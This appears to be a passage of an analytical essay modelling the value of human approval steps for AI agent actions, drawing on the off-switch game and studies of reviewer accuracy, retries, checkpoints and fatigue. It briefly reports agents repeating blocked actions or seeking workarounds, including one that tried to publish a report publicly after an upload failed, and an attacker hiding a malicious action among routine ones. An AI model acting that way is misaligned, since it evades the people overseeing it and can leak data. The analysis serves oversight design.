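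People also work very inefficiently with an aid when they match faces rather than judge coloured dots, according to *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024). *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than people did with a machine whose d' was 3. So people can pool evidence reasonably well, but they seem to give a machine's evidence too little weight.

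Reviewers can also give an automated check too much weight, particularly when it marks where to look. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that correct marks on a mammogram help people search and incorrect marks hinder them. A prompt that highlighted one suspicious line of a script could draw the reviewer's attention away from a worse one.

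### Asking the person first

One remedy is to collect the person's judgment before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI on ten datasets, including medical images, fake news and deepfakes. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement.

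The alternative was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Berger and colleagues also apply signal detection theory, but they define a "hit" as accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" as accepting wrong advice. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% and 53% of these cases, respectively.

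Berger and colleagues conclude that people who receive advice are too poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take it. Reluctance seems to account for most of the difference between the two arrangements, because average d' is almost the same for people taking advice (0.43) and tiebreakers (0.48), while average c falls from 0.63 to −0.31. These averages pool very different tasks, so they are only a rough guide. By the same averages, though, always taking the AI's side in a disagreement would have been right about as often as asking the tiebreaker, without taking up anyone's time.

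Siding with the AI more often helps when the AI is usually right and all errors are equally bad. In an approval step, errors cause very unequal losses, and the classifier may be far more sensitive than the reviewers. Suppose two standard reviewers with their criteria at the midpoint vote alongside the machine from the example, and the majority decides whether an action runs. Together they catch 91% of harmful actions, slightly more than the machine alone, but reject 5.3% of acceptable ones instead of 0.4%. The value per action falls from 0.085B to 0.038B. Using the best common criterion for the two reviewers raises it only to about 0.067B.

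Berger and colleagues found a similar limit in their own data. In a test of detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. When the AI explained its advice, following that advice sometimes beat the independent vote, because the tiebreakers were barely better than chance.

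## Graded harm, retries and multi-step tasks

The formula pHL − (1 − p)FB − k assumes that every harmful action does the same damage, that a rejection is final, and that actions don't affect one another. But harm can vary in severity, an agent can retry after being rejected, and an early mistake can spoil later steps.

### When some harm is worse than other harm

Let U be the value to the user of running an action, compared with refusing it. U is positive for acceptable actions and negative for harmful ones. In the binary model it takes only two values, B and −L. If it can take any value, rejecting an action gains −U, and the value of review over approving everything becomes

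V = E[−U × P(reject given U)] − k,

where E stands for the average over all proposed actions.

The old formula still works if L and B are averages, H is the share of total harm that the reviewer stops rather than the share of harmful actions, and F is the share of the total value of acceptable actions that the reviewer blocks.

Suppose that 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful. Eight of them lose 10 × B each and two lose 460 × B each, so the average is still 100 × B. These three reviewers all reject 22.7% of acceptable actions:

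| Reviewer | Minor harm caught | Serious harm caught | Harmful actions caught | Total harm stopped | Value per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 0.55B |
| Better at serious harm | 73% | 95% | 77% | 93% | 0.71B |
| Better at minor harm | 88% | 35% | 77% | 39% | 0.17B |

The last reviewer is plausible, since players of scalex.dev's browser game caught obvious deletions and a disguised data leak at about these two rates. A team that tests its reviewers should therefore weight each planted command by the damage it would have done.

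### Asking a person who may be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analysed graded harm from the agent's side. In the game, a robot wants what is best for a human but is unsure how good its next action would be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Switching off is worth 0 and acting is worth U, so a robot that does not ask can expect the larger of E[U] and 0. If it asks, it gets U when the human approves and 0 otherwise. The gain from asking is

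**Δ = E[U × P(approve given U)] − max(E[U], 0).**

This is the gain over the better default, before subtracting the review cost k. When U takes only two values, it reduces to the binary formula.

If the human is rational, Δ is never negative. Asking gives a different result from acting at once only when the human refuses, and the difference is −U. It gives a different result from switching off only when the human approves, and the difference is U. A rational human refuses only if U is negative and approves only if it isn't, so asking is never worse than either default. Δ is positive whenever both good and bad outcomes are possible, even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good.

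The argument fails if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an error-prone human who approves with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/τ)),

where τ measures how error-prone the human is (they call it β). With τ close to 0 the human is always right, and with a very large τ they flip a coin. In between, they make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of saving 10 minutes and a 10% chance of losing 60. Acting without asking saves 9 − 6 = 3 minutes on average.

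| Human | Approves if the action is good | Approves if it is harmful | Average value of asking | Gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 0% | 9.0 min | +6.0 min |
| τ = 10 min | 73% | 0.2% | 6.6 min | +3.6 min |
| τ = 60 min | 54% | 27% | 3.3 min | +0.3 min |
| τ = 100 min | 52% | 35% | 2.6 min | −0.4 min |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 1.5 min | −1.5 min |

The more unsure the robot is, the more human error is tolerable. If the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10%, acting is worth 9.3 minutes, and asking the human with τ = 10 now loses about 2 minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler has poor judgment, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

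The gain also splits into two parts, much like the value of free review earlier:

Δ = Cov(U, approval) − |E[U]| × P(override).

The covariance measures how closely the human's approvals follow the true value of the action. An override is a human decision that reverses what the robot would have done alone, and the last term is the value that overrides would lose if they happened at random. For the human with τ = 100, these two terms are 1.1 and 1.5 minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution.

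Their model of human error probably overstates the value of an approval step, because it makes the worst actions the easiest to recognise. The human with τ = 10 approves the 60-minute loss only once in 400 times. In signal detection theory, errors depend on how suspicious an action looks, and a disastrous command can look ordinary.

If the agent decides when to ask, its confidence matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the human benefits most when the robot is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one gets less done.

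The user and the agent may also know different things, since the user knows what they meant and the agent may know better what its command would do. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this kind of situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent can always defer to a fully informed, perfectly rational human, but that partial information can give it a reason to bypass the human. Simple remedies, such as telling the human more, may backfire.

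### The riskiest action may not be the one to review

Once actions differ, each one has its own p, H, F, L, B and k. A reviewer with limited time might start with the actions most likely to be harmful, but these are not always the ones where review helps most. Compare a long, obscure script with a short command, both with L = $1,000 and B = $10:

| | Long script | Short command |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 5% | 2% |
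| Reviewer's hit rate | 20% | 90% |
| Reviewer's false-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of reading | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Value of review over approving unread | $7.05 | $17.31 |
| Value of refusing unread over approving unread | $40.50 | $10.20 |

The script is riskier, but this reviewer can hardly judge it. The best policy is to refuse it unread and use the time to review the command.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, found a similar problem with answers from language models. They built 720 answers from public data, half of them wrong, and allowed a reviewer to check 144. One queue ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that risk by how serious the error was and how easily someone could correct it from the evidence.

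Both queues left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But the second contained about 102 errors that could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 43 in the first. After those corrections, 72% of the wrong answers remained with the second queue and 88% with the first.

Weighted by seriousness, the second queue left more error unreviewed (67% compared with 55%), because many of the serious errors were hard to correct. The benchmark is artificial, and its creators set the ratings for ease of correction by hand. Raising the underlying scores by 0.2 removed the second queue's advantage.

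Ease of correction also matters less at an approval step than in this test, because a reviewer can stop a harmful command without knowing how to fix it. The closest equivalent is how well the reviewer can recognise the harm.

### When a rejection is not final

After a rejection, the agent may reach the same goal in another way. Suppose an acceptable action is worth W to the user, and after a rejection the agent gets the same result with probability g, after a delay that costs D. The blocking loss is then

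B = gD + (1 − g)W.

In the earlier example of a script that saves half an hour, B rises from one minute to about 2.5 minutes if the agent finds another route only 95% of the time.

A user can raise g by correcting the agent instead of just refusing. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real coding sessions, distinguishes corrections from rejections. In its example of a correction, the user keeps the goal but points out a data field the agent overlooked. In its example of a rejection, the user undoes the agent's work and asks for a completely different approach.

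Corrections can also raise L. In the branch deletion example, restating the request took 2 minutes and L was 100 minutes. If refusing the command had meant spending 20 minutes deleting the old branches by hand, L would have been 82 minutes.

Retries can lower L, however, because the agent may propose the harmful action again. Suppose it does so with probability q after each rejection, and the reviewer judges the action afresh each time. Let s be the chance that the reviewer stops the action for good. The reviewer has to reject it now, and then either the agent drops it or the reviewer goes on to stop the repeat:

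s = H × (1 − q + qs), so s = H(1 − q)/(1 − qH).

The first rejection therefore averts L × (1 − q + qs) instead of L. If the agent never gives up, s is 0, because the reviewer will eventually approve the action.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often agents retry. It tested five fairly small language models on simulated customer-service tasks, where an automated checker blocked any action that broke a formal policy. When the checker reported only that the action had not run, it blocked 983 calls for 620 distinct actions. If agents repeat a blocked call with a constant probability q, these counts imply that q is about 37%.

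The table applies this rate, and a much higher one, to the standard reviewer with the criterion at the midpoint. The agent repeats harmful and acceptable actions equally often, and L is 100 × B. The values exclude the time spent on repeated prompts.

| Chance of a repeat q | Harmful actions stopped for good | Acceptable actions stopped for good | Value at p = 1% | Value at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
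| 0 | 77% | 23% | 0.55B | −0.15B |
| 37% | 68% | 16% | 0.53B | −0.09B |
| 90% | 25% | 3% | 0.23B | −0.003B |

Indiscriminate retries have much the same effect as raising the criterion. They reduce the value of review at a base rate of 1%, where the midpoint was the best criterion, and increase it at 0.1%, where this reviewer rejects too many requests. A reviewer who remembers the first request would probably reject the repeat more reliably than assumed in the table, but a tired one might approve it.

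Ideally, the agent would repeat only the actions that the reviewer wrongly rejected, and giving a reason for each rejection may help. When the checker in LEANGUARD named the violated rule and added a hint, it blocked 719 calls for 526 actions, which implies a q of about 27%. Agents met the missing requirement and then carried out 9.1% of the denied actions, up from 5.5%. The rise in task success, from 68.9% to 70.9%, could be due to chance. Sankar and colleagues' checker also applied fixed rules, so agents could not get a forbidden call approved by repeating it without meeting the requirement.

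Some agents look for a way around a refusal instead of repeating the request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a bare "denied" encourages both behaviors. It describes a longer refusal message that includes who refused, a statement that the action did not run and, for firm rules, a ban on workarounds. It also suggests ending the agent's turn after several refusals, but does not specify how many.

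A workaround can be worse than the original action. In one incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. If a rejection could lead to something like this, the workaround's expected harm must be subtracted from L, or added to B if the original action was acceptable. A workaround can also be safer. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, reports in an early account of its own product that when its classifier blocks an action and explains why, the agent can usually continue in a narrower way.

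### When to check during a long task

The off-switch game has a single decision, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can make all the later steps useless. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and lets the agent learn when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more practical problem of choosing the steps after which the agent should stop so that the user can check its work.

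They first watched eight people supervise AI agents on five tasks each. These people usually looked at the final result, searched the history from the beginning if something was wrong, told the agent how to fix the mistake, and waited while it repeated the remaining steps. The model has a time cost for each stage:

- **Confirmation:** checking whether the work so far is right
- **Diagnosis:** inspecting the steps since the last check, one by one, to find the first error
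- **Correction:** telling the agent what to do differently
- **Redo:** waiting for the agent to repeat the wrong step and those after it

Each step has some probability of being right, and once one step is wrong, so is everything after it. The expected time from one check to the end of the task is

confirmation + P(no error) × (time for the rest) + Σ P(first error at step m) × (diagnosis + correction + redo + time for the rest from step m).

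The sum runs over the steps since the last check. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the shortest total time. Correcting errors doesn't affect the choice of checks, because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

One of their tasks, filling an online shopping cart, had eight steps. Each step had a success rate of 87.5% and took 20 seconds to redo. The chance of an error in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41%. If there is an error, a check after step four saves the agent from repeating the last four steps, which takes 80 seconds. The check therefore saves 33 seconds on average and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that (ignoring diagnosis and the chance that a repeated step fails again).

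Each such check is an approval step for a block of work. In the formula, p is the chance that the block contains an error, L is the time saved by finding it now, B is the time lost looking for an error that isn't there, and k is the time to confirm. Zhou and colleagues assume that users always notice an error and never raise a false alarm, so H = 1 and F = 0. If the standard reviewer checked the work and each false alarm led to 20 seconds of searching, the halfway check would save 0.41 × 0.77 × 80 − 0.59 × 0.23 × 20, or about 23 seconds.

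Detection wasn't perfect in Zhou and colleagues' own observations. The first eight participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of their 40 trials. A missed error does extra damage in this model because the user treats everything before the last check as correct and searches only the later steps.

In a test of the model, 48 participants did three kinds of task with a simulated agent: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task once with intermediate checks placed by the model and once with a single check at the end. With the intermediate checks, the average time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

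Intermediate checks reduced the time participants spent by about 29% when the agent made an early error and 2% when the error came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Participants spent more time confirming, but less time diagnosing errors and redoing work.

The 13.54% may not carry over to ordinary use, since every task in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of such tasks would contain no error, and an intermediate check would only take up time. On the other hand, in the model, first errors are most likely in the early steps, where checks help most, while the experiment spread them over the task. The experiment also compared the model only with checking at the end, so it doesn't show that the model's timing is better than a simple rule such as checking halfway.

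The checks in this model come after the agent has acted, which makes sense if it can redo the work, but they can't replace approval before an irreversible deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the redo cost, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

The spread of errors is also why, in Darapaneni and colleagues' model, about a fifth of an agent's actions are worth reviewing even when the expected harm per action is only a third of the review cost.

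### When more prompts make the reviewer worse

The formula treats H as fixed, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. If H falls as the number of prompts rises, each extra prompt also makes the reviewer less likely to catch harm in the others. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 prompts a day, 1% of them harmful, with L = $1,000. If one more prompt lowers H by a tenth of a percentage point, the reviewer misses an additional 100 × 0.01 × 0.001 × $1,000, or $1, of expected harm in the other prompts. That is five times the 20 cents it costs for the reviewer to spend 12 seconds reading the extra prompt.

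In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 agent actions. An automated guard ran some of them directly and escalated the others to a reviewer who was perfectly reliable up to a certain number of prompts. After that, the reviewer's reliability fell by two percentage points per prompt, to a minimum of 20%.

| Prompts before fatigue | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
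|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest rate was below 100% because of the fatigue curve Turan assumed. Turan says this is a modelling result, not a measurement of real people. The percentages are also specific to a hard set of actions. Two-thirds of those actions needed approval or blocking, so a tired reviewer has far more dangerous actions to miss than in ordinary use.

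The simulation also counts only the dangerous actions that reviewers approve. If tired reviewers approve more of everything, they also raise fewer false alarms, which could offset some of the loss when the base rate is low.

Attackers can also exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, and never when it escalated 26%.

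### Benefits outside the formula

A team may want a person to approve actions for reasons other than preventing immediate harm, and these reasons can enter the calculation in different ways.

Accountability means that somebody can answer for a decision afterwards. If the team values a record of who approved what, it can subtract that value from k, because it gets the record whether the reviewer approves or rejects the action. But if the reviewer clicks through prompts without reading them, the record shows only who clicked, and its value may be close to zero.

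A legal duty to have a person review certain decisions is usually better treated as a constraint that removes "approve unread" from the options, leaving only review or refusal. If the team could legally skip review by paying more for insurance, for example, the extra premium that review saves would also be subtracted from k. Fines that follow only from harmful actions belong in L, and counting them again as a legal benefit would overstate the value of review.

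Verdicts can also help an agent's developers improve later versions. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) describes systems in which people's corrections become the next round of training data. In the model, this benefit is the future harm that one more verdict prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that one verdict lowered the base rate by one in 100 million over the next 100,000 actions. With L = $1,000, this benefit would be worth $1. Wrong verdicts could make it negative. It can also be nearly zero for a single reviewer when a system takes a majority vote, since *Knowing What You Know* notes that removing one person rarely changes the result.

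Accountability, legal compliance and feedback are hard to price, but the formula gives the minimum they would together have to be worth to justify the approval step. For the standard reviewer at p = 0.1%, with B at $10 and 12 seconds of reading, that minimum is $1.70 per action if the criterion is at the midpoint, but only about 10 cents if it is optimal.
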